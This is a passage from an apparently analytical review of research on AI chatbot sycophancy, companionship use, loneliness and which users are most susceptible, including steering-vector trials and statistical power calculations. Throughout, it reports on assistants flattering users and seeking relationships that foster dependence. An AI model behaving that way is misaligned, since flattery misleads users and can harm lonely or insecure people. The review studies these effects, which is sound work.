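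Intensive use on its own was associated with higher well-being (0.27). This doesn't fit well with the idea that heavy users suffer most, and it suggests that the purpose of use matters as much as the amount.

The researchers also tested whether the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger for people with few close ties. They found no reliable difference, and the data were about six and a half times as likely under a model without one. Their estimate is imprecise, though. For someone whose social circle is one standard deviation smaller than average, the link could plausibly range from −0.08 to −0.50, compared with −0.22 for someone with an average circle.

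The preprint links intensive use to higher well-being for everyone, and more strongly for people with small social circles (0.36 for someone whose circle is one standard deviation smaller than average, against 0.14 for someone whose circle is one larger). But El Cronista and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) both reported that intensive use went with poor well-being among people with small circles. The confusion may come from the fact that people with small circles did have lower well-being overall.

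PhillyVoice quotes Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, as saying that in many cases people feel more lonely when they engage with AI. El Cronista points out that the survey can't establish this.

### Following the same people for longer

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start did not reliably have lower well-being a year later, after accounting for their earlier well-being and current use. The coefficient was −0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

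But people who started out as intensive users tended to remain so, and those who did had slightly lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the difference. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. However, each of these indirect links was only 0.02 or 0.03, and the researchers measured current use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed after losing a job, stopped going out and talked to a chatbot instead would produce the same pattern.

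*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study by researchers at Aalto University, examined Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika from the year before they started using it and the year after, according to *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, a Russian news report by Rambler. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased in these users' posts relative to control groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who said they had turned to the chatbot when they were lonely, bereaved or going through a break-up. Such troubles could have led people both to start using the chatbot and to write gloomier posts, and the control groups account for this only if their members were going through similar troubles.

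There is some evidence that loneliness and heavy chatbot use each increase the other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. The summary appears on an app maker's website, which is a reason for some caution. Moen also describes short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both results can be true, because a single conversation can ease loneliness for a while even if regular use leaves someone with fewer friends a year later.

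The best evidence that use itself matters comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. People who gave them up for two weeks were less lonely afterwards than the others (a coefficient of −0.10, *p* = 0.03). They also met more people face to face and spent more time with them. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to using AI (−0.16, *p* = 0.02).

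Very little of this seems to involve emotional conversation, since 84% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant. Asking a colleague to explain a spreadsheet can also lead to a chat about the weekend. If that is the main reason for the change, assistants can make people lonelier without flattering them, and removing the flattery would not solve the problem. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who agreed to give up AI for two weeks may have made a special effort to see their friends.

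The experiment's results are also an average across active users, most of whom are neither lonely nor looking for company. A break could help people with few friends the most, because each extra conversation means more to them, or the least, because they have fewer people to ask for help.

### Assigning people to emotional conversations

People who talk to assistants about their feelings may be different to begin with, so researchers can ask a wider range of people to do it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 89 people used ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. They talked about stress, health or difficult relationships, or tried to befriend the assistant. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet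 and AI as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health and earlier AI use, and deliberately recruited lonelier people for both.

Attachment to AI rose by 61% among people who had these conversations and by 28% in the comparison group. The estimated difference is 33 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64. By the end, 40% of the people who had the conversations agreed that they felt attached to their assistant. They also saw AI as more empathetic than before.

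One participant said of ChatGPT, "They helped me feel smart, validated, and like a good person." When the participant felt they had done something wrong, the assistant reminded them that they were only human. This resembles the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues describe. The participant also cried when saying goodbye to the assistant. This is only one person's account, and the comfort may have been deserved, but the case suggests how flattery and attachment could reinforce each other.

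Dependence on AI, however, did not differ reliably between the groups. The estimated difference was −0.7 percentage points, with a plausible range from −12 to +10. The active group relied more on AI as a main source of emotional support (2.5 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but they were no more likely to say that it had reduced their time with friends and family. Because the researchers recruited lonely people for both groups, the results tell us about lonely people but can't show whether they react differently from others. The researchers name gender, mental health and earlier use of AI as possible moderators.

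Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a larger sample and controlled the assistant's behaviour more precisely. They ran two trials with British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people chosen to match the census talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

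The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking AI joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model made by Meta. While a language model works on a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking and added more or less of it:

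$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers the model normally produces, *v* is the relationship-seeking pattern and *λ* is the dose of that pattern. The five versions of the AI ranged from *λ* = −1 (cold and formal) to *λ* = +1 (very warm). Instructions in ordinary language are less dependable than this method, because the user's own requests can override the instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters or British politics.

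| Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Willingness to confide in it | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The topic had a larger effect on reliance than the AI's manner did. People who talked about personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who talked about politics.

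People also enjoyed the warm versions more at first, but this faded, and the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in ratings of engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, particularly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers call this pattern a separation of "wanting" from "liking", an idea from addiction research.

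After four weeks, the warm versions of the AI had no detectable effect, compared with the cold ones, on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once.

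An AI can seek a relationship with users without being sycophantic, for example by telling jokes and claiming to have missed them while disagreeing with everything they say. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the two behaviors may share a cause, since companies train assistants on people's reactions to short conversations, and these reactions overstate how much people will like a warm assistant after a month. If flattery worked the same way, heavy users might tire of it but still want to come back, though none of these experiments tested that.

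### Attachment and addiction

This evidence can also be read sceptically, since people become fond of many things they use every day, and being sad to lose an assistant doesn't make someone an addict. In the ChatGPT trial, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, and the average for problematic use was 1.20. In the five-week study, attachment grew but dependence did not, and even then people on average slightly disagreed that they felt attached.

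Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment was highest with a moderately warm AI (*λ* = 0.5) and lower with the warmest one, which people found off-putting. This differs from the usual pattern with drugs, where a larger dose generally brings stronger dependence. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 has a warmth of about 0.3, fairly close to the peak, so the finding is not entirely reassuring. But they think displacement, in which chatbots crowd out healthier activities, describes their results better than addiction does.

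The researchers' most worrying figure is that 23% of participants came to want the AI more and like it less over the month, which they describe as a signal of dependency. This doesn't show that 23% of people are prone to dependency, because the group was no larger than chance would produce. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both.

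Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative, because it shows that the AI's behaviour did shift some people towards wanting it more while enjoying it less. For every 23 people who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more reacted this way. For people who had a warm AI and also talked about personal matters, it was about one more in every 11. But the researchers defined the affected group by how its members reacted, and the main results don't show whether they had been lonelier than other participants beforehand.

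Saying goodbye is similarly ambiguous. At the end of the main trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Some were probably just being polite, as people often are to machines. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high for people who had talked to the AI for a month as for people who had talked to it once, which suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation.

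The sceptical reading is persuasive about typical users but less so about the small group that Phang and colleagues found, because a trial's average would barely change if one user in a hundred were badly affected. Researchers also protect their participants, and four or five weeks of short, supervised conversations cannot reproduce the long nights of talking that preceded some of the crises reported in the press.

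Unlike the people in these trials, heavy users also choose how much they talk to an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues gave everyone the same 12 conversations, so lonely participants could not respond to flattery by talking more often. To learn whether flattery leads lonely people to use an assistant more, researchers would have to assign lonely people and others to flattering or neutral assistants and let everyone talk as long as they liked.

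## The case that people who need approval are affected most

People with plenty of company can still lack approval. Someone with a partner, close friends and a good job may still wonder after every meeting whether her colleagues thought her a fool. If she asks an assistant, it will probably reassure her as often as she likes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single conversation, people rated a flattering assistant higher than a neutral one on "esteem support", meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.73). This was the largest gap among the four kinds of support they rated, and it implies that about 77% of the flattered group would rate their assistant above the neutral group's average.

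Approval-seekers would be more susceptible than others if this support also moved them more. Several traits could have that effect:

| Trait | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Need for approval | A lasting wish for praise and reassurance from others |
| Low self-esteem | A poor opinion of oneself overall |
| Unstable self-esteem | An opinion of oneself that rises and falls sharply, for example after a compliment or a snub |
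| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance, with a hunger for admiration |
| Anxious attachment | Fear of abandonment and a strong wish for reassurance in close relationships |
| Social anxiety | Fear of other people's judgement |

These traits can occur together, but people with different traits may react differently to praise. A narcissistic person may fully believe a compliment, while a person with low self-esteem may long for it and then dismiss it.

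### Two theories of praise

*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) compares two theories of how people react to feedback about themselves. Self-enhancement theory holds that people want to think well of themselves, so they welcome praise. Kwang and Swann trace it to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. Self-verification theory, which Swann proposed in 1983, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-image makes the world more predictable. It predicts that someone who thinks she is disorganised will prefer evidence that other people think so too.

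The disagreement can be written as an equation. Let *P* be 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and let *S* be 1 for people with a good opinion of themselves and −1 for people with a poor one. How well a person receives the feedback is then

$$R = aP + b(P \times S)$$

Here *a* is how much everyone prefers praise, and *b* is how much people prefer feedback that matches their self-image. A person's reactions to praise and criticism differ by 2(*a* + *bS*). The table uses invented values of *a* and *b*.

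| What people want | *a* | *b* | Preference for praise, good opinion of self | Preference for praise, poor opinion of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, all equally | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Praise, most of all if they lack esteem | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Praise and confirmation | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Confirmation only | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The claim that people who lack esteem are the most susceptible requires *b* to be negative, and older research on feedback gives little support for that. Self-enhancement theory, in its simple form, predicts that *b* is zero, while self-verification theory predicts that it is positive.

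Some psychologists cite a 1993 paper by Sedikides as proof that the wish for praise is the stronger motive. Kwang and Swann object that only one of its six studies measured participants' existing views of themselves. In that study, the general preference for praise (0.50) was about as strong as the preference for feedback that matched those views (0.46). If the two preferences add together in people with a good opinion of themselves and oppose each other in people with a poor one, the first group strongly preferred praise and the second hardly cared either way.

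Kwang and Swann then pooled the results of dozens of studies and concluded that both motives matter but affect different kinds of response. Swann was partly judging his own theory, but a review from 1975 had already found that the wish for praise influenced people's feelings and not their judgements. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) tested this division in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*. They gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with good and poor opinions of themselves, then recorded how well participants thought it described them and how they felt. Participants felt better after favourable feedback, but that doesn't show they believed it.

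If the division also holds for assistants, people with low self-esteem would enjoy flattery as much as anyone and might come back for more, but would believe it less. That would make them less susceptible in the strict sense, though they could still end up more exposed. The division would also fit the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation drove people's enjoyment and one-sided facts changed their attitudes.

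People with low self-esteem may not always discount praise for this reason, though. *When flattery gets you nowhere* (Gagne, Khan and colleagues, 2008) found that people in relationships were less inclined to discount positive feedback if they had high self-esteem. But the study was about how people protect a relationship from an attractive alternative, so those who discounted the feedback may have done so out of loyalty to their partner.

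### When the flatterer can't leave

Kwang and Swann found an exception to self-verification, the preference for feedback that matches one's view of oneself. When people with a poor self-image risk rejection, they seem to stop looking for feedback that confirms it, apparently because they want to keep the relationship. The preference holds when the risk is low, as in many secure marriages.

*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports interviews with seven undergraduates about their use of ChatGPT. Students with different attachment styles all valued it as a safe place to talk without judgement. Self-verification theory implies that people with a poor opinion of themselves should feel free to prefer a candid assistant to a flattering one, because an assistant can't end a friendship. But the lack of risk could also make these conversations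 the one place where they let themselves enjoy a compliment, and seven interviews can't settle which is more common.

The theory also requires the praise and the self-image to be about the same thing. Suppose Nadia thinks she is a poor writer but is sure that her sister was rude to her. An assistant tells her that her short story is brilliant and that she was right to be angry with her sister. Self-verification theory predicts that she will doubt the praise for her story but believe that she was right to be angry. Generally low self-esteem might therefore not protect her from sycophancy that endorses an opinion she holds firmly.

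Most of this research concerned feedback from people, and people might react differently to machines. However, *Reflecting the Self* (Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz, 2026) cites early experiments in which people treated computers with politeness and reciprocity, even when the machines gave very few social cues.

### The nearest tests with AI

None of the experiments with flattering assistants described here measured any of the six traits in the table of definitions, so the claim that these traits make people more susceptible to sycophancy is an inference. The closest tests measured general personality traits. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable sign that neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood that often accompanies low self-esteem, changed the effect of flattery. Agreeableness made no reliable difference in their experiments or in the three-week trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues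 let people choose an assistant, a majority chose the flattering one, but the published comparison of choosers covers their reasons and topics, not their self-esteem.

The closest thing to a randomised test is a study of narcissism. Besser and colleagues showed 527 older adults, with an average age of 73, one of two short videos of a robot helping someone make tea. In one, the robot spoke gently, noticed the person's trembling hands and offered support. In the other, it spoke in a flat voice and kept to the task. Participants imagined themselves in that person's place and rated how noticed, acknowledged and valued they felt.

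Beforehand, participants had answered questions about two sides of narcissism. "Admiration" covers self-promotion and the pursuit of affirmation ("I am great"), and "rivalry" covers hostility and sensitivity to threat ("I want my rivals to fail"). The published estimates imply these advantages for the warm robot over the cold one, in standard deviations of feeling recognised:

| Trait | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
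|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Rivalry | 0.98 | 0.38 |

People who scored high on admiration felt more recognised by either robot, but admiration did not detectably change the warm robot's advantage. Each standard deviation of admiration added 0.06 to that advantage, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.22. The warm robot's advantage was smaller among people who scored high on rivalry. Besser and colleagues had predicted that rivalry would make people feel less recognised mainly with the cold robot. They describe the result as support for their hypothesis, although it went in the opposite direction.

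In this study, the people who most wanted admiration gained about as much from the robot's warmth as others did, and the more hostile ones gained less. That doesn't fit the idea that narcissists welcome whatever a machine offers. But the robot was warm without being sycophantic, participants only watched a video, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. They also cite an earlier study in which empathic replies from voice assistants worked particularly well on people higher in narcissism.

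*When the market asks no price* (2026) compares an assistant's agreement to "narcissistic mirroring", because the agreement confirms the user's self-image without testing it. The Next Web's *Narcissism, Machiavellianism, and the people who lean hardest on AI* examines whether narcissism and other "dark" traits predict how people use chatbots. Neither addresses whether narcissistic users are more easily swayed by sycophancy.

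### Anxious people and reassurance

One study also links anxious attachment to how people use ChatGPT. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. They measured attachment anxiety with statements such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner". People with more attachment anxiety engaged more emotionally with ChatGPT, trusted it more and were more likely to follow its suggestions, for example on their writing style. People who avoid closeness trusted it less.

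These are correlations, and the researchers did not measure how much ChatGPT flattered anyone. Greater trust might make anxious people easier to sway, though prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference in the three-week trial. Wang and colleagues also measured trust with a single question about whether ChatGPT gives accurate information, which may not show much about whether a user believes its compliments.

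PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* similarly reports that people with more attachment anxiety tended to become more emotionally attached to conversational AI, and that this emotional attachment was associated with problematic use. The link between anxiety and problematic use also varied with how readily people see human qualities in machines. These findings and the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which a tendency to become attached predicted loneliness, make it plausible that anxiously attached people are heavy users. They don't show that the same amount of flattery influences anxiously attached people more than others.

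None of these studies measured social anxiety. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, by Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, comes closest. In its first experiment, 100 people talked to two versions of a chatbot, one of which wrote as if it had symptoms of anxiety. People with anxiety felt a stronger connection to that version, although they knew it was an AI. This is closer to self-verification than to a craving for comfort, but a chatbot can resemble a user without praising them, and general anxiety is not the same as fear of being judged.

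People who need approval might also receive more flattery because of what they ask for. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which anxiously attached people sought more reassurance from chatbots. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that prompts asking for validation of an inflated self-image drew an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for prompts proposing something unethical. The paper attributes this to a cycle in which users receive affirmation, return with similar questions and receive more. The audit tested only prompts, so the cycle is a conjecture about what real users would do.

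People with low self-esteem also don't typically have an inflated self-image. Du and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people with high self-esteem draw out flattery more readily in some contexts. A confident user may say her plan is excellent, which gives the assistant something to agree with, while an insecure user may ask what is wrong with hers.

### The parts of flattery

Whether a person welcomes flattery may also depend on its form. Rehani and colleagues developed the Social Sycophancy Scale with three samples totalling 877 people. Its eight statements about a chatbot's behaviour are divided into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants read a chatbot's conversations and rated it on each statement. They also rated how much they trusted it and whether they would use it themselves.

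The table shows how each part correlated with those ratings in the second and third samples, of 291 and 295 people:

| Part | Example statement | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
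| Whole scale | All eight statements | −0.08 and −0.11 | −0.01 and −0.01 |

Scores on the whole scale were almost unrelated to whether people wanted to use the chatbot, because excitement attracted them and obsequiousness put them off. Excitement may not be especially sycophantic, since an enthusiastic chatbot can still disagree. In the second sample, instructions to flatter raised the scores for uncritical agreement (*d* = 2.17) and obsequiousness (*d* = 1.85) far more than the score for excitement (*d* = 0.46).

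The readers were judging a stranger's conversation, and people may be more forgiving of praise they receive themselves. Rehani and colleagues note that flattery can create a good impression even when it is plainly insincere. They did not measure the readers' need for approval or self-esteem, and they leave the role of the recipient's personality to future research. Whether approval-seekers react differently to each part is therefore untested.

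The parts of sycophancy could have very different effects on someone with a poor opinion of himself. If he writes "I'm useless at my job", an assistant that agrees uncritically will confirm his view, and an obsequious one will tell him he is wonderful. Self-verification theory predicts that he will find the agreement more believable, even though it may do him more harm. Self-enhancement theory predicts that he will prefer the praise. Neither theory makes an obvious prediction about excitement, which may appeal to him just because the assistant seems interested.

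Praise can also lose its value once people see how freely an assistant gives it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some people valued its validation and described benefits to their mental health. Others found its feedback meaningless because it would validate any position. Some lost motivation and began to question their work when they realised their confidence had rested on flattery. People who already had a poor opinion of themselves might take that discovery as proof that they were right.

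## Could the experiments have detected a more vulnerable group?

In the experiments that varied flattery, neither people with few social ties nor agreeable people reacted to it reliably more than others. These groups may be no more susceptible, or the experiments may have been too small to reveal a difference. Showing that flattery affects two groups differently takes far more people than showing that it affects people at all.

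### Why differences between groups are hard to find

An exam question in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a statistics blog post, describes a study with an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average effect. If the effect differs between men and women by half the average effect, the study has only about a 10% chance of detecting that difference.

A 2023 follow-up post explains the factor of 16. When researchers split participants into two equal halves and compare the effect in each, the estimated difference is twice as uncertain as the estimated average effect, so they need four times as many people to estimate it as precisely. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the number they need quadruples again, to 16 times as many.

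The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had about 341 people in each group, and flattery shifted the preference between AI and human advice by *d* = 0.19. Suppose the researchers had divided each group into a more isolated half and a less isolated half, with about 170 people in each. The standard errors would be roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{341} + \frac{1}{341}} \approx 0.077 \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4}{170}} \approx 0.15$$

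An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For estimates to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.43, more than twice the average effect. To produce a difference close to that size, flattery would have had to shift the isolated half by about 0.40 and have no effect on the other half.

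The same approximation works for the live experiment on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, where flattery made people feel 1.03 points more in the right (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). The interval implies a standard error of about 0.115, so the standard error for a difference between two halves of the sample would be about 0.23. The detectable difference would then be about 0.64 points, such as a shift of 1.35 points in one half and 0.71 in the other.

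One published result suggests that the rule of thumb holds. The standard error was about 0.14 for flattery's average effect on people's wish to use the assistant again. It was nearly twice as large, 0.27, for the estimated difference in that effect between men and others.

Researchers can detect somewhat smaller differences if they use people's full scores on a trait instead of splitting people into halves. If the scores follow a bell curve, the smallest detectable difference between halves in the three-week trial falls from 0.43 to about 0.34. Differences become harder to detect if researchers test many traits and correct for the number of tests. If only one of about 21 traits mattered in the live experiment, the correction would raise the smallest detectable difference from 0.64 points to about 0.9.

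The people who cause most concern are also likely to be a small minority, which makes any difference harder to find:

| Share of participants in the vulnerable group | Extra effect needed, three-week trial (*d*) | Extra effect needed, live experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| A tenth | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| One in fifty | 1.53 | 2.30 |

These figures are for a single test, with no correction for multiple comparisons and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. If one person in fifty were more vulnerable, each group in the three-week trial would have included about seven such people. If flattery had affected those seven 1.5 standard deviations more than everyone else, the average effect would have risen by only 0.03 standard deviations.

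Medical researchers have the same problem. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a cancer trial with 240 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's overall benefit. If the treatment helped only the half of patients with high-grade tumours, researchers would have a 48% chance of detecting that difference. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give a "false sense of consistency", because a trial of the usual size is generally large enough to detect a difference between groups only when that difference is about twice the overall effect.

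For this reason, the researchers went too far when they wrote of the three-week trial and its companion studies that flattery's effects "did not concentrate" among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Their tests did not detect such a concentration, but that doesn't show there was none. Cheng and colleagues' claim that "almost anyone" can be susceptible is safer, because it requires only that flattery sways ordinary people, even if it sways some people twice as much.

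### Who was missing

Both teams recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The three-week trial's sample matched the country's population demographically, but that doesn't ensure it matched in loneliness or mental health. A severely isolated person is probably less likely to sign up, and someone in the middle of a breakdown is unlikely to complete 12 conversations on schedule. About 16% of the participants given an assistant didn't complete all 12. The researchers found no reliable difference in dropout between the groups, so dropout probably didn't distort the average effect much. But if troubled people left every group at the same rate, few of them would remain for a test of who is vulnerable.

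The samples also included nobody under 18, although Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". The average age in their experiments was 38, so there were probably few very old people.

Other gaps came from the researchers' efforts to protect participants. They limited the live experiment to low-stakes quarrels and instructed the assistant to offer to skip any sensitive topic. Afterwards, they told all participants that they had assigned the assistant's opinion in advance and that it was not a real judgement. These protections were sensible, but they also meant that the experiment could reveal little about how flattery affects someone in crisis.

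### What a narrow range does

Even if some lonely people take part, researchers may struggle to see the effect of loneliness if participants are too similar. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a page from a brain research unit in Cambridge, points out that restricting the range of one variable makes it harder to detect how that variable changes an effect. The standard error of such an estimate is roughly

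$$\text{SE}_{\text{slope}} \approx \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *s* is the standard deviation of the trait. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, adds 0.2 to the effect size of flattery. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. With that spread and 341 people per group, researchers would have about a 52% chance of detecting the link. If the spread were half as wide, they would have a 17% chance and would need four times as many people to make up for it.

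More participants would not help if the danger begins only at a level of vulnerability that nobody in the sample has reached. A study of people aged 20 to 50 might find that age has nothing to do with broken hips, however many people it included. Similarly, flattery might affect mildly lonely people about as much as everyone else but do far more harm to someone who has spoken to nobody for a month.

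### What the experiments do rule out

The null results are still somewhat informative because the researchers who ran the three-week trial chose their traits in advance and tested directly whether each one changed flattery's effect. Many medical researchers don't run such tests. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites a review in which only 27% of trials from 2005 and 2006 reported a formal test of this kind.

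Results for frequent AI users were also similar across studies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their first leaning than it moved other people (*p* = 0.02). This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent users were easier to flatter into their own opinions. The effect of the advice also didn't differ reliably between people who named flattery as a drawback of AI and people who didn't. Both results are for the advice as a whole, which included useful information as well as flattery.

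The experiments would probably have detected an effect that was very heavily concentrated in one group. The next table gives the approximate chance of detecting several patterns, each of which would produce the average effect the researchers found. These figures are again for a single test without correction.

| Pattern | Three-week trial, preference for AI advice | Live experiment, feeling right | Live experiment, willingness to repair |
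|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of people account for the whole effect | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Half of people account for the whole effect | 70% | Over 99% | 95% |
| A tenth of people are affected three times as much as the rest | 24% | 99% | 44% |
| Half of people are affected twice as much as the rest | 13% | 85% | 23% |

So it is unlikely that flattery sways only a small group of isolated or agreeable people. The evidence against a twofold difference is much weaker. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* treats a null result as evidence against a moderator only if the test had very high power to detect the smallest difference that matters. The live experiment comes reasonably close to that standard for feeling right, although correcting for multiple tests would cut its power from 85% to about 50%. The three-week trial falls well short. More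 tests like it would help only slowly, since three independent tests, each with a 13% chance of detecting the difference, would all miss it about two times in three.

The table also somewhat overstates the experiments' ability to detect differences between people because it assumes that researchers measured the traits accurately. Short questionnaires, such as Cheng and colleagues' personality survey, give noisy scores, which make real differences harder to detect.

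### A study that could settle it

Researchers could detect a more vulnerable group much more easily, with the same number of participants, by recruiting people who score very high or very low on the trait being studied. For loneliness, they could give a short questionnaire to several thousand people and invite only the loneliest and least lonely fifths. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect of flattery rises steadily with loneliness, the difference in effect between those fifths will be about 1.75 times the difference between the lonelier and less lonely halves of the population.

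Suppose that flattery affects the lonelier half of people more than the other half by 0.19, which is as large as the average effect in the three-week trial. A study that recruited people at every level of loneliness would need about 3,500 to finish for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A study that recruited only the loneliest and least lonely fifths would need about 1,130. At the three-week trial's dropout rate, about 1,340 would have to start, which is close to the size of that trial. But that trial divided its participants among four groups, and this study would need all of them in two, one with a flattering assistant and one with a neutral one. Adding a smaller number of moderately lonely people would help to show whether the risk rises steadily or jumps at some point.

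The number of participants needed also depends on what researchers expect to find. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes traits that reverse an effect from traits that remove or only weaken it. A reversal would be relatively easy to detect, for example if flattery comforted lonely people but made others less satisfied with their friends. Detecting weaker influences takes many more people. According to the blog Data Colada, if 100 people are enough to find an effect, showing that something reduces it by 70% takes about 800.

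Showing that lonely people are not more susceptible would be harder. In their experiment with warning banners, Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that there was no meaningful benefit only if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of *d* = 0.15 or more. If researchers applied the same limit to the gap between the two fifths, and no gap existed, about 5,600 people would have to finish the study to give a four-in-five chance of showing that.

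Researchers would also have to recruit beyond paid panels, for example through bereavement services, clinics and care homes. They could not ethically give a very flattering assistant to people already in crisis. But they could randomly assign some of them to keep their usual assistant and others to use a less flattering version of it, so nobody would receive more flattery than before.

Three weeks is also too short. In the earlier trial, the shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted, but the researchers don't know whether such effects grow or level off over months. A six-month study could first give everyone the same number of conversations, to measure susceptibility at equal exposure. It could then let participants talk to their assistant as much as they liked, so researchers could see whether the people it had influenced most also used it most.

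## Do assistants flatter some people more than others?

Outside an experiment, an assistant's replies depend on what users tell it, what they ask about, what it has stored about them and which product they use. If any of these is associated with loneliness, ignorance or a need for approval, people with those traits will encounter more sycophancy than others, even if a flattering reply affects everyone equally.

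Researchers usually test this by sending a model messages and changing one detail at a time. This shows clearly what the model responds to, but adding a line such as "I am a beginner" imitates a beginner poorly, because a real beginner would also ask different questions.

### Beginners and experts

An assistant might humour beginners or defer to experts. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested this by giving seven small language models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Each message named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the right answer is B". In some versions the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, such as a professor of computer science.

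Claimed expertise changed any one model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, while rates across models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. The numbers that models compute while working on an answer also showed largely overlapping patterns for claimed beginners and experts, which suggests that the models made little use of the claim. Grammar mattered more than claimed expertise, and models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "They believe".

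All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and could answer only with a single letter, so the test can't show whether a current assistant softens its criticism for someone who sounds unsure.

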